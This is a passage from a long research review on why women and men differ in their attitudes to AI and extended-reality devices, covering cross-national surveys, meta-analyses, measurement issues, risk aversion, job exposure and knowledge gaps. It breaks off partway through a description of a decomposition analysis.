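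The two sources show a gap in the same direction but different levels of interest. In the Security.org survey, 25% of people without smart glasses said they were likely to buy a pair within a year, five times YouGov's figure. The wording and timing of the questions may explain some of the difference, but neither figure is a safe forecast of sales. Many camera glasses have no display, so a person can own a pair without having used AR. The figures also don't cover VR headsets.

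Opinion may also have shifted since the academic studies. Bell (2026) reports in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that by July 2026 an online backlash was changing how people wore Meta's smart glasses, and whether they wore them at all. In *The connected gaze* (2026), an interview study for the European Data Protection Board, the sociologist Yann Bruna describes smart glasses as tools people use to watch each other and collect evidence in everyday disputes. The glasses give the wearer power over the person being watched, though more and more people find themselves in both positions.

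The German surveys asked participants to imagine themselves only as wearers of the glasses. A woman who would never buy a pair may still meet someone wearing them on a train or at work, and she could feel quite differently about that than about owning them.

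## How far the gaps hold across countries, ages, samples and wordings

Most of the figures so far come from American adults, and many of the others from students or paid volunteers in Europe. The 10-point gap on whether AI is advancing too quickly might therefore be specific to the United States, to 2026, or to Pew Research Center's wording of the question.

### Twenty-five countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) is the broadest test. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. People answered by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and mostly online in Australia and the United States.

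Poushter and colleagues found that the share of people who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in "many" countries, according to the overview of their report, or in "some", according to its chapter on concern. They mention no country where men were more concerned.

In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, a gap of 15 points (d of about 0.35). When Pew asked Americans the same question in 2024, the gap was 9 points (d of about 0.2). Yet the British were less concerned overall than Americans, so a country's overall level of concern is a poor guide to the size of its gender gap.

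Counting only the countries with statistically significant gaps understates how common gaps are, because a survey can miss a real gap. The samples outside the United States averaged about 1,180 people, and in a sample of that size a true gap of 5 percentage points would reach significance less than half the time.

Another problem is that people in some countries are much less likely to choose an answer. In India, about a quarter of people gave none of the three answers, compared with 2% in the United States. If women without an opinion tend not to answer while men without one pick an answer anyway, the gender gap in a country like India partly reflects a difference in willingness to answer.

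The clearest reversal comes from *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), a survey in which 68% of women and 59% of men approved or strongly approved of AI. This gap (d of about 0.2) is similar in size to many of the American ones, but in the opposite direction.

The question's wording doesn't easily explain why women approved of AI more than men in this survey. Navigator Research also asked Americans for a general verdict on AI, and men were 16 points more favourable than women. The survey's age doesn't explain the result either, since American women were already less enthusiastic than men in 2021. The participants may have been unusually keen on technology, as 63% of them approved of AI, but that alone wouldn't make women more approving than men. Until someone repeats the survey, its result is a real exception to the usual pattern.

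### Age

Age differences in the United States have changed much faster than gender differences. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share of each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 43% | 12 points |
| 2024 | 39% | 59% | 20 points |
| 2026 | 55% | 59% | 4 points |

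Young Americans seemed relatively relaxed about AI in 2024, but in 2026 they were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64 (47%). The gender gap in excitement, by contrast, hardly changed between 2021 and 2024.

McClain and Park do not split the age groups by gender, so young women may account for more of the recent rise than young men. The gender gap in expecting to benefit from AI is almost equally wide among teenagers and adults, which is still the best evidence that the gap holds at different ages.

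In many other countries, age matters more than gender. 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United Kingdom, the difference between these age groups was 15 points, equal to the gender gap.

*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that women trusted AI less than men did and were less willing to adopt it, as in earlier research. But older participants trusted AI more than younger ones, contrary to the usual age pattern, and non-white participants trusted it more than white ones. The researchers had expected neither of these last two results.

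### Education and politics

Women and men differ slightly in age, schooling and party, and each of these affects opinions about AI. A simple multiplication shows how much of a gender gap this could produce:

gap from composition = difference between women's and men's shares in a group × difference in opinion between that group and everyone else

Trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively differs strongly by party. Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats have this trust, counting people who lean towards each party. If women were 10 points more likely than men to be on the Democratic side, the 18-point party difference would create a gender gap of about 2 points (0.10 × 18).

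Age composition also explains little of the gender gap, even in Greece, where concern differs by 41 points between age groups. If the share of women who are over 50 were 5 points higher than the share of men who are, that would add only about 2 points to the gap in concern. Differences in composition this small can't produce a gap of 10 or 15 points. The American gap in 2021 remained after Pew adjusted for party and education.

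In about half of the 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But schooling alone is unlikely to explain the gender gap, because Pew found a wider gap among AI experts, who are highly educated, than among the public.

A gender gap that remains after statistical adjustment can still vary between groups. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) measured two political attitudes among 472 people in Serbia. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. Men who scored high on either measure had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women who scored high had more positive ones.

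If men are more positive, as they are in most studies, the gap should be widest among the least authoritarian people and should shrink or reverse among the most authoritarian. That would be an important limit on the general finding. But the researchers tested many traits and combinations of traits, which makes a chance pattern more likely. In their second study, of 112 Germans and 117 Serbians, the traits that predicted attitudes differed between the countries. The Serbian result needs to be tested in a larger sample before anyone applies it elsewhere.

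### Pooled estimates

Three meta-analyses, each averaging the results of many studies of attitudes to computers and other technology, provide a benchmark from before chatbots. *Meta-Analysis on the Attitudes of Active Teachers* (Guillén-Gámez and Rodríguez-Fernández, 2022) lists their average gender gaps, all in men's favour, as d = 0.23 (Whitley, 1997), 0.19 (Liao, 1999) and 0.17 (Cai and colleagues, 2017).

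*Gender Differences in Computer-Related Attitudes and Behavior* (Whitley, 1997) found that most differences were small and that the largest were among high-school students. Cai and colleagues included no study later than 2014.

These averages are close to many of the American gaps on AI, such as 0.18 for trusting its information and 0.24 for thinking it is advancing too quickly. Much of the gender gap on AI may therefore be an older gap on technology that now extends to AI. The gaps on driverless cars and sex robots are too wide to be explained entirely this way.

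Guillén-Gámez and Rodríguez-Fernández pooled 73 results on 21,325 working teachers and found almost no overall gender difference (d = −0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.15). But the individual results varied widely. About 97% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce, and the width of the interval implies that results typically lay about 0.7 from the average. Most of the inconsistency came from 13 results that combined several kinds of attitude in one score.

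Separate averages for each kind of attitude are more informative:

| Attitude to technology among teachers | d (positive means men scored higher) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.43 |
| Beliefs about technology | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.23 |
| Feelings about technology | −0.34 | −0.52 to −0.16 |

The last row would mean that female teachers feel better about technology than male teachers do. That is hard to reconcile with several studies the researchers cite, in which female teachers were more nervous about it. The category includes anxiety questionnaires, on which a higher score means more anxiety. If the average included some of those scores without reversing them, it would count women's anxiety as a positive attitude. The near-zero overall figure is therefore weak evidence that teachers are an exception.

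Pooled averages can also be too large because journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. One way to check for this is to compare journal articles with doctoral theses and conference papers, as Guillén-Gámez and Rodríguez-Fernández did. They found that the type of publication made a significant difference only for feelings about technology.

*A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines whether the link between students' opinions and their intentions depends on gender. Attitudes predicted intention better in studies with a higher proportion of men, while gender hardly affected the other links. This fits the American pattern in which many women use chatbots without expecting much good from AI. But the analysis compares whole studies, and mostly male samples may also differ from mostly female ones in field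 of study or country.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found that consumers' average resistance to AI was small (d = 0.21) and varied with the context, the year and the research method. The paper did not study gender, but a gender gap of the same size could easily vary as much for the same reasons.

### Women who are unsure and men who overclaim

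Women choose "not sure" more often than men, which could make them look less enthusiastic than they are. When Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on people's own lives, 22% of women and 16% of men were unsure. Among people who gave a view, 22% of women and 35% of men expected a positive effect. Excluding unsure respondents widens the gap slightly, from 12 points to 13.

A harsher test is to count the additional 6 points of unsure women as optimists. The gap would then shrink to 6 points. It would close only if more than half of all unsure women, and none of the unsure men, were optimists. That is implausible, because fewer than a quarter of the women who stated a view are optimistic.

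Men, conversely, may overstate how much they know about AI. In the same survey, 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about it. Poushter and colleagues found a similar difference in about half of the 25 countries they surveyed, and an especially wide one in Hungary (49% of men and 27% of women). Nobody checked whether these people had heard as much as they thought. If a quarter of the American men who said "a lot" were exaggerating, and none of the women were, that would account for nearly all of the gap.

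Researchers can measure overclaiming by adding invented terms to a list of real ones and counting the people who claim to know them. IBTimes UK headlined its article on the Shorenstein Center's study "Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge", which is consistent with the suspicion that men overclaim more than women.

Overclaiming can distort an adjusted gap, even though it doesn't directly affect what people say about their hopes and worries. Suppose that women and men know equally much, that men exaggerate their knowledge, and that people who report more knowledge also like AI more. A researcher who holds self-rated knowledge constant will then wrongly attribute part of the gender gap to knowledge. An adjusted gap that shrinks towards zero is therefore weaker evidence for the role of knowledge than it seems, unless the researcher tested what people know.

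Describing the technology in more human terms seems to affect the gender gap less. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examined whether humanlike descriptions of a system make people trust it more. The difference between men and women was not significant in its first study (p = 0.13) or its second (p = 0.48). In the first, 53% of men's answers and 49% of women's favoured the humanlike version. Taken separately, the men's result was significant and the women's was not, but that doesn't show that such language works only on men.

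### Whether a scale measures the same thing in women and men

A good questionnaire should give about the same score to a woman and a man who are equally afraid of AI. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. Without it, a gap in scores may not mean that one gender is more afraid.

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues, is short enough to show how it can fail. Two of its five statements measure acceptance (trusting AI and expecting it to benefit humanity). The other three measure fear: being afraid of AI, expecting it to destroy humanity and expecting it to cause mass unemployment. For each statement, the usual model is:

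answer = starting point + sensitivity × fear + noise

Invariance requires that the same statements group together for women and men, that each statement is equally sensitive to fear in both groups, and that women and men who are equally afraid give each statement the same score on average.

If more women than men worked in offices where colleagues had lost their jobs to software, women might agree more readily with the statement on unemployment without being more afraid of AI. If that raised women's answers to that statement by 0.6 points, their average over the three statements would rise by 0.2. With a standard deviation of about one point, this would produce a d of 0.2, as large as many published gender gaps, even if women and men were equally afraid of AI.

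To test whether a scale works the same way for women and men, researchers fit the model to each group separately, then force the sensitivities and starting points to be equal and check whether the fit becomes much worse. If one statement causes the worse fit, they can drop it or let it differ between the groups. They can't run this test on a single poll question because there are no other answers to compare it with.

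Yu, Huang and Wu (2024), in *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, developed 21 statements about ChatGPT and gave them to 516 Taiwanese students. They found five groups of statements in a random half of the sample and confirmed them in the other half. Because both halves included women and men, this shows that the structure is repeatable, but not that it is the same for each gender.

Men scored higher than women overall and on seeing ChatGPT as a useful tool, a tutor and an important trend. Men and women did not differ significantly on seeing it as a threat or as someone to talk to. Yu and colleagues note that Sindermann's team also found men higher on acceptance and no significant difference on fear. In Pew's American figures, too, the gap between men and women is wider for hope than for pessimism.

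The absence of a gender gap in perceived threat is less certain than the gap in enthusiasm. With 350 women and 166 men, a difference of just under d = 0.18 would not be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a gap of the usual size. Russo and colleagues did find more anxiety among women than men in Italy.

### Small and convenient samples

When a survey recruits students or online volunteers, the make-up of the sample can create a gender gap. Women made up 75% of the German sample behind Sindermann's scale, 77% of the British sample and 35% of the Chinese sample. The Chinese participants were also the most accepting of AI and the least afraid of it. About two-thirds of all the men were Chinese, compared with about a quarter of the women, so pooling the countries without adjusting for this would mostly compare Chinese men with German women. Men would then look more accepting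 of AI, and women more afraid of it, than they would in comparisons within each country.

How respondents are recruited can also affect the gap within one country. Yu and colleagues posted their questionnaire on Facebook, Instagram and online forums. If a larger share of the men than of the women who replied were computing students, part of the gap would be due to field of study rather than gender.

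Gender differences found in very small samples may also fail to hold up after correction for multiple comparisons. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) compared 71 men with 28 women on 16 questions. Two differences looked significant before correction, one in concern about the underrepresentation of minorities (p = 0.007) and one in satisfaction with ChatGPT's results about occupations (p = 0.004). The researchers' correction for 16 comparisons required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. Neither difference passed, and the researchers rightly call the results exploratory.

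In a study of about 40 women and 40 men, the gap between their averages has to reach about 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44) to be statistically significant. If the true d is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true difference. Detecting a d of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 400 women and 400 men. Many academic studies of attitudes to AI and headsets have far fewer participants than that, whereas Pew's main surveys easily exceed it.

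### Non-binary respondents

Ordinary surveys also include too few non-binary people to compare them with women or men. Non-binary people gave only 33 of the 2,505 answers in the first study of *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, or about 1.3%. A percentage based on 33 answers has a margin of error of about 17 points. At a rate of 1.3%, a survey would need some 30,000 participants to include 400 non-binary people, so researchers have to recruit them deliberately.

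Bozkir and colleagues' eye-tracking survey hints that non-binary people are less comfortable than women. If larger studies confirm this, women would be more cautious than men but not the most cautious group, and surveys that leave out non-binary people would miss this.

### The findings ranked by how well they survive

The table lists the findings from most to least robust. Lower enthusiasm ranks above greater worry because it also appears in studies that found no clear gender difference in fear.

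| Finding | What it survives | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Women expect less good from AI than men | Changes of year, teenagers and experts, adjustment for party and education, removal of "not sure" answers | Reversed in one European survey on approval of AI |
| 2. Women trust AI less | Different questions and samples in the United States | Size depends on the machine's role; no gap on trust in the German study of XR glasses |
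| 3. Women worry more about AI | Probability samples in the United States and the United Kingdom | Not significant in every country, on every fear scale or for every harm |
| 4. Women use AI less often | American surveys of daily use and desktop browsing records | The gap in ever using a chatbot has nearly closed in the United States |
| 5. Women are less accepting of virtual and mixed reality | Several countries and devices | No probability samples; no gap among Flemish teachers or for digital avatars in Dubai |
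| 6. The gap shrinks among anxious or authoritarian people | One sample each, of 335 people in Italy and 472 in Serbia | Imprecise in Italy; different predictors in the German sample |

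## Risk aversion and exposure to harm as explanations

Women are less enthusiastic about AI than men in many countries and age groups, so the gap probably has a fairly general cause. Some researchers think the cause is risk. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Women are on average more averse to risk than men.
2. AI's effects are uncertain.
3. Women stand to lose more than men if those effects are bad, mainly because of the jobs they do.
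4. Women therefore judge AI to be riskier than men do.

Most people would agree that AI's effects are uncertain. If women are more risk-averse or more exposed to harm than men, either difference could therefore produce a gender gap on its own. A woman who dislikes taking risks may distrust AI even if she has no more to lose than anyone else, and a woman with a lot to lose may distrust it even if she enjoys taking risks. The distinction matters because better protection for clerical workers would narrow the gap only if exposure to job loss is part of the cause.

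The argument also assumes that using AI is riskier than doing without it, which isn't obvious. A bookkeeper who expects all her competitors to use AI might think that refusing to use it is the bigger risk, in which case risk aversion would push her towards AI. Surveys are therefore needed to find out whether risk aversion makes people warier of AI.

### The survey by Borwein and Magistro

The most direct test is *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro, Michael Alvarez, Bart Bonikowski and Peter Loewen, published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. The five social scientists surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada (Hedrih 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). The respondents came from a YouGov opt-in panel and answered in November 2023, according to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences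 in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*.

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that generative AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so neither group leaned towards agreeing on average.

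The gap is 0.49 points on an 11-point scale. Answers on such scales typically have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points, which would make d about 0.16 to 0.20, close to the gap NORC found in trust in AI's information. Magistro's team also found the 0.49-point gap similar in size to the gender gap in attitudes to international trade, which women tend to view less favourably than men.

The interviews took place a year after ChatGPT's release, when most people had never used a chatbot. According to The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing*, women have since caught up with men in trying AI but not in confidence or trust, so a new survey would probably still find a gap in perceived risk. It is less certain that the link with risk aversion has lasted, because people who have never used a technology may rely on their general feelings about risk, while regular users can judge it from experience.

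### Why "11% more likely" is wrong

Many readers met the result in a garbled form. Women were "about 11% more likely than men" to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), published by Magistro's own university. Euronews (2026) repeated the claim. The figure comes from dividing one average by the other:

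4.87 ÷ 4.38 ≈ 1.11

Women's average rating was 11% higher than men's, but averages alone can't show how many women and men hold the view. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.75 points, about 48% of women and 41% of men would be above the midpoint, making women 17% more likely to be above it. A different distribution would give different figures.

Even the correct percentage describes the gap poorly, because it depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same 11 answers from 1 to 11, the averages would be 5.87 and 5.38. The gap would still be 0.49 points, but women's average would be only 9% higher than men's.

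### A sure $1,000 or a coin toss

To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options pay $1,000 on average, so taking the guaranteed money avoids uncertainty without lowering the average payoff. The researchers classed people who took the guaranteed money as risk-averse and those who chose the gamble as risk-takers. Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men, both among people with a university education and among those without one.

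Women and men who chose the gamble rated AI's risks about equally. A clear gender gap appeared only among people who took the sure money. This supports the idea that risk aversion matters, but the lottery answers don't explain the whole gap, because risk-averse women and risk-averse men still rated AI's risks differently.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, if women were 15 percentage points more likely than men to take the sure money, and people who took it rated AI's risks one point higher than those who gambled, the lottery answers would account for a gender gap of 0.15 points (0.15 × 1). That is less than a third of the actual gap.

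The remaining gap could arise because the measure of risk aversion is crude. The lottery question groups someone who takes the sure $1,000 but might gamble if the sure amount were $950 with someone who would still refuse to gamble at $400. If the women in the risk-averse group were more risk-averse than the men in it, we should expect a gap between them. A series of choices with different sure amounts would show whether they were.

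The lottery may also measure financial need, since someone whose rent is due may take the sure money, and women on average earn less than men. The odds in the lottery are known, whereas nobody knows the odds that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. A person can be comfortable with known odds but dislike unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity. The lottery also puts no one else's money at stake, so it doesn't measure how people feel about gambles with other people's lives or jobs. Magistro's statement that risk is "a key part of the puzzle" seems about right, but the lottery measures only part of people's attitudes to risk.

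Women also saw AI's benefits as less certain. In response to open-ended questions, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits are, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were not sure or that there are none. Women and men who were equally averse to risk would therefore still differ about AI, because it looks riskier to women. Risk aversion would explain why women care about the uncertainty, but it would not explain why they see more of it.

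### When the job gains are certain

The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment in which participants read about a company that was considering adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that adoption would create more jobs at the company than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. Participants then rated their support for the company's plan on a five-point scale.

When the odds of a good outcome were 100%, women supported the plan almost as strongly as men. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 and men's 2.98, a gap of 0.35 points. Women's support for regulation also rose as the odds worsened, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. An earlier conference abstract by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same pattern for government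 intervention.

This is better evidence than the lottery because the researchers controlled the odds. It also counts against the idea that women simply dislike AI, since women and men supported it at similar levels when it was certain to create jobs. Most Americans, however, expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, which is more like the 30% scenario.

Magistro concluded that "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment doesn't quite show that, because lowering the chance of a gain makes the outcome worse as well as less certain. The table shows both effects for an imaginary company that would either gain or lose 100 jobs. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the outcome typically lies from its average.

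| Chance of a net gain | Average outcome | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +100 jobs | 0 |
| 70% | +40 jobs | 92 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 30% | −40 jobs | 92 |
| 0% | −100 jobs | 0 |

A 70% chance of avoiding job losses is exactly as uncertain as a 30% chance. If women differed from men only in disliking uncertainty more, the gender gap should be about as wide at 70% as at 30%, and it should close again at 0%, where job losses are certain. If women instead object more strongly to job losses, the gap should keep growing down to 0%. Women's support fell more sharply than men's as the odds worsened, which fits either explanation. The scenarios stopped at 30%, and adding one at 0% would be an easy way to tell the two explanations apart.

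### Whose jobs are exposed

A job is "exposed" to AI if AI could save a worker much of the time its tasks now take. Exposure can be good or bad for the worker. For example, a translator with high exposure might translate twice as much, or she might lose her job.

On this definition, women are more exposed than men nearly everywhere. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined an exposure score for each type of occupation with employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO). A country's exposure is the average of the scores, weighted by how many people work in each occupation:

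national exposure = sum of (workers in occupation × exposure of occupation) ÷ all workers

By this measure, women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries. The median gap is 13.7% of national exposure. Differences in how many women and men do white-collar or sales work explain 87.8% of the variation in this gap across countries. Men are more exposed in a few countries where many women work on farms or in household businesses.

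| Country | Women's exposure | Men's exposure | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.317 | 0.228 | 39% higher |
| Philippines | 0.296 | 0.221 | 34% higher |
| India | 0.200 | 0.224 | 11% lower |
| Pakistan | 0.197 | 0.234 | 16% lower |

The gap is wider in the ILO's highest category of exposure, which in high-income countries includes 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's, according to the United Nations University's *The AI Gender Trap*. *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most* (Munis, 2026) claims that women's jobs are three times more likely to be automated, probably based on these figures. The figures support a narrower claim, that women are almost three times as likely to be in the most exposed jobs, though more than 90% of employed women in these countries work in less exposed ones.

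Munis also cites a Brookings Institution analysis of the 6.1 million American workers who are both likely to face disruption from AI and poorly placed to adapt. Of these, 86% are women, many of them secretaries, receptionists and clerks. Brookings found that women who lose such jobs are more likely to leave the labour market, whereas men in highly exposed jobs tend to move to other work. The premise that women have more to lose is clearly right for those in this group, but they are a small part of the workforce.

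The pattern reverses for robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that exposure to robotics was 1.11 standard deviations above average in the American occupations with the lowest share of women and 0.48 below average in those with the highest. Women are therefore less exposed than men to machines that lift and carry, though more exposed to software that writes and files documents.

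### What has happened to employment so far

Exposure matters to this argument only if it leads to harm, and some early figures on jobs are now available. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) compared US employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026.

| AI exposure score of the occupation | Growth in men's employment | Growth in women's employment |
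|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| 3.5 | 17.8% | 0.5% |

These are estimates of how growth changes as exposure rises. Women's employment in highly exposed occupations stayed flat while men's grew quickly, and the difference came largely from workers without a bachelor's degree. Missing out on that growth put women at a disadvantage, but a woman in one of these occupations would not necessarily have seen colleagues lose their jobs.

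The comparison also begins more than three years before ChatGPT, so some of the difference may be unrelated to generative AI. Smith notes that it is too early to tell whether AI will lead to job losses or gains in the long run. American women were already less enthusiastic about AI than men in 2021, so events since then can't have created the gap, though they could help to sustain it.

### Whether exposure explains the worry

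Showing that women are more exposed to harm does not establish that exposure is why they worry. Murugan and colleagues suggest that exposure may explain why women and people in rich countries are less optimistic about AI, but they did not test this on individuals. Borwein and Magistro's team did, but their measure of exposure has a flaw.

The team used education as its main measure of exposure, reasoning that people with degrees can adapt more easily to a changing job market. University-educated people did rate AI's risks lower. But a degree often leads to office work, which is the kind of work AI can do. Murugan and colleagues found that the share of white-collar workers accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. An accountant with a degree therefore counts as less exposed when exposure is measured by education, but highly exposed when it is measured by occupation.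 Education is a better measure of a person's ability to cope with disruption than of how likely disruption is.

Education can't explain much of the gender gap. Hedrih notes that women are overtaking men in higher education, so by this measure they would soon be the less exposed group. Women also rated AI as riskier than men with the same level of education did.

Supplementary analyses with scores for each occupation test more directly whether exposure to AI at work explains the gender gap. Among people without a university education, women worked in more exposed jobs than men. But Borwein told Munis that women saw more risk than men both in jobs that AI complements and in those it threatens. If exposure at work were the main cause, women and men with similar exposure should have given similar ratings. Among risk-averse people, men reacted somewhat more strongly than women to their own level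 of exposure.

The most exposed jobs are also too rare to add much to the average gender gap in worry. About 9.6% of women and 3.5% of men hold them, a difference of about 6 points. Even if people in those jobs were 50 points more likely than everyone else to be worried, that difference would add only about 3 points to the gender gap (0.06 × 50). Milder exposure spread over many jobs could add more.

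Several results from other surveys are hard to square with an explanation based on jobs alone:

- Teenage girls have no careers to lose yet, but are less hopeful about AI than boys by about as much as women are less hopeful than men. They could be thinking about the careers they expect to have.
- Driving lorries is mostly men's work, yet more women than men opposed driverless lorries in 2021.
- Indian men are more exposed to AI than Indian women, so they should be more concerned. Pew's 25-country survey included India but reported no such reversal, though many Indians gave no answer.
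- Women in Uğur and Dursun's Turkish survey were no more anxious than men about AI replacing jobs.

Evidence on use at work also suggests that women and men respond differently to the same exposure. *From Exposure to Adoption* found that the gender gap in European workers' use of generative AI in 2024 was concentrated among the most exposed workers. Within the same broad occupation, the gap was still 4.0 percentage points after adjustment for industry, workplace size and part-time work. Women and men working in different broad occupations can't explain this remaining gap, although they may do quite different tasks within the same occupation.

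Fear for jobs doesn't seem to explain women's lower use either. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, among people in Britain who named job displacement as a risk of AI, few women or men used generative AI frequently (10.4% and 12.7%). The gap was much wider among those who named mental health (11.6% of women and 23.5% of men), which may have more to do with concern about harm to others than with respondents' own prospects.

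AI can also harm people outside work. Deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI) are aimed mainly at women, according to Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023). Biased software can also affect who gets a job interview, a loan or a diagnosis. A woman whose job is safe could therefore reasonably see AI as a threat. Borwein and Magistro's exposure measures would miss this, so their study can't rule out a broader version of the exposure explanation. To test that version, researchers would have to ask people about their experience of online abuse and check whether women and men with similar experiences still differ in their views of AI.

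### The "white male effect"

Long before chatbots, psychologists were debating why women see more risk in technology than men do. One influential explanation focuses on why some men see so little risk.

For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz asked about 1,500 Americans to rate 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men saw less risk than white women, non-white women and non-white men, whose ratings were fairly similar. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. They were better educated, richer and more conservative than other people, and trusted experts and institutions more. The remaining white men were not very different from everyone else.

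A later survey by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, published in 2000 as *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, found a similar pattern. The pattern is a problem for any theory that women are naturally more cautious, since that would predict a similar gap between women and men of every race. Finucane and colleagues instead proposed explanations based on power, status and trust, because people who run and profit from a technology have good reason to feel safe with it.

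Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007): people tend to dismiss evidence of danger when accepting it would threaten activities that give their group status. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, the white men most sceptical about environmental and gun risks were those who valued hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. Little of the white male effect remained once the researchers accounted for these values.

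For AI, this account predicts a different distribution of answers than risk aversion does. If women are generally more risk-averse, their whole distribution of perceived risk should sit slightly higher than men's. If a subgroup of men produces the gap, most men should answer much as women do, while a minority answers very differently. Either pattern could produce the averages that Borwein and Magistro's team found. For instance, if 70% of men had the same average as women (4.87) and the other 30% averaged 3.24, men overall would average 4.38.

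Pew's results slightly favour the explanation that the gender gap comes mainly from a minority of enthusiastic men. The gap is wider for hope than for pessimism, as we would expect if that were the case. The wide gap among AI experts also fits, since people whose careers depend on AI have the most reason to play down its dangers, though this is also true of the women among them.

The evidence on politics points the other way. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that men saw less risk than women in AI generally, in AI for medical diagnosis and in driverless cars, but that people saw more risk the more conservative they were. An increase of one standard deviation in conservatism went with an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in the perceived risk of driverless cars and 0.14 for medical diagnosis. The result for AI in general was in the same direction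 but not statistically significant. Measuring fiscal instead of social conservatism gave similar results, so religious or traditional people's dislike of new machines is not the whole explanation. Jovančević and colleagues likewise found that Serbian men who favoured authority or group hierarchy were more negative about ChatGPT.

The findings on race don't fit the white male effect well either. The effect would lead us to expect the most trust among white men, but in *From tools to thieves*, non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants did.

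None of these is a full test, because an average for all conservatives or all white people could hide a subgroup of white men with very little concern. A full test would compare white men who hold hierarchical and individualist values with everyone else, and check whether the gender gap disappears when those men are excluded. Pew's American samples are large enough to split by race and gender, but Pew would need to add questions about those values. If such a subgroup exists for AI, it may well have different politics from the men who were unconcerned about nuclear waste in 1994.

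## Knowledge, confidence and support at work as explanations

Risk aversion and jobs exposed to AI explain only part of the gap between women and men, and some researchers try to explain the rest by differences in experience. They argue that women have had less contact with AI, feel less competent with it and get less encouragement to use it, and that people are wary of what they don't know well. If they are right, training and encouragement should narrow the gap in use and perhaps in attitudes.

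### The New York Fed's survey

The most cited evidence is *The gen AI gender gap*, by Iñaki Aldasoro and four other economists. Three of the five are from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper uses answers from 890 American heads of household surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in February 2024. In the previous 12 months, 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI, a 13-point gap. For weekly use, the shares were 19% and 12%.

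Respondents also rated their knowledge of AI tools from 1 (nothing at all) to 7 (a lot). Men averaged 3.40 and women 2.71, a d of about 0.4. To find out how much this gap matters, the economists compared women and men who were alike in income, education, age, race and several other respects, and then also controlled for their answers to other questions.

| What the economists held constant | Remaining gap in use |
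|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 points |
| Demographics | 10.4 points |
| Demographics, privacy and trust | 7.5 points |
| Demographics, expected benefits and risks for one's work | 8.4 points |
| Demographics and self-rated knowledge | 0.5 points |

Demographics explain only about 2 points of the gender gap. Accounting for knowledge reduces the remaining 10.4-point gap by 9.9 points, compared with 2.9 for privacy and trust and 2.0 for benefits and risks. These reductions add up to 14.8 points, more than the remaining gap, because the factors overlap. People who know a lot about AI also tend to trust it and expect to gain from it.

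A decomposition divides up the overlap:

1. Predict use from gender and demographics, and note the gender gap.
2. Predict use again with all the other factors included at once, and note how far the gap falls.
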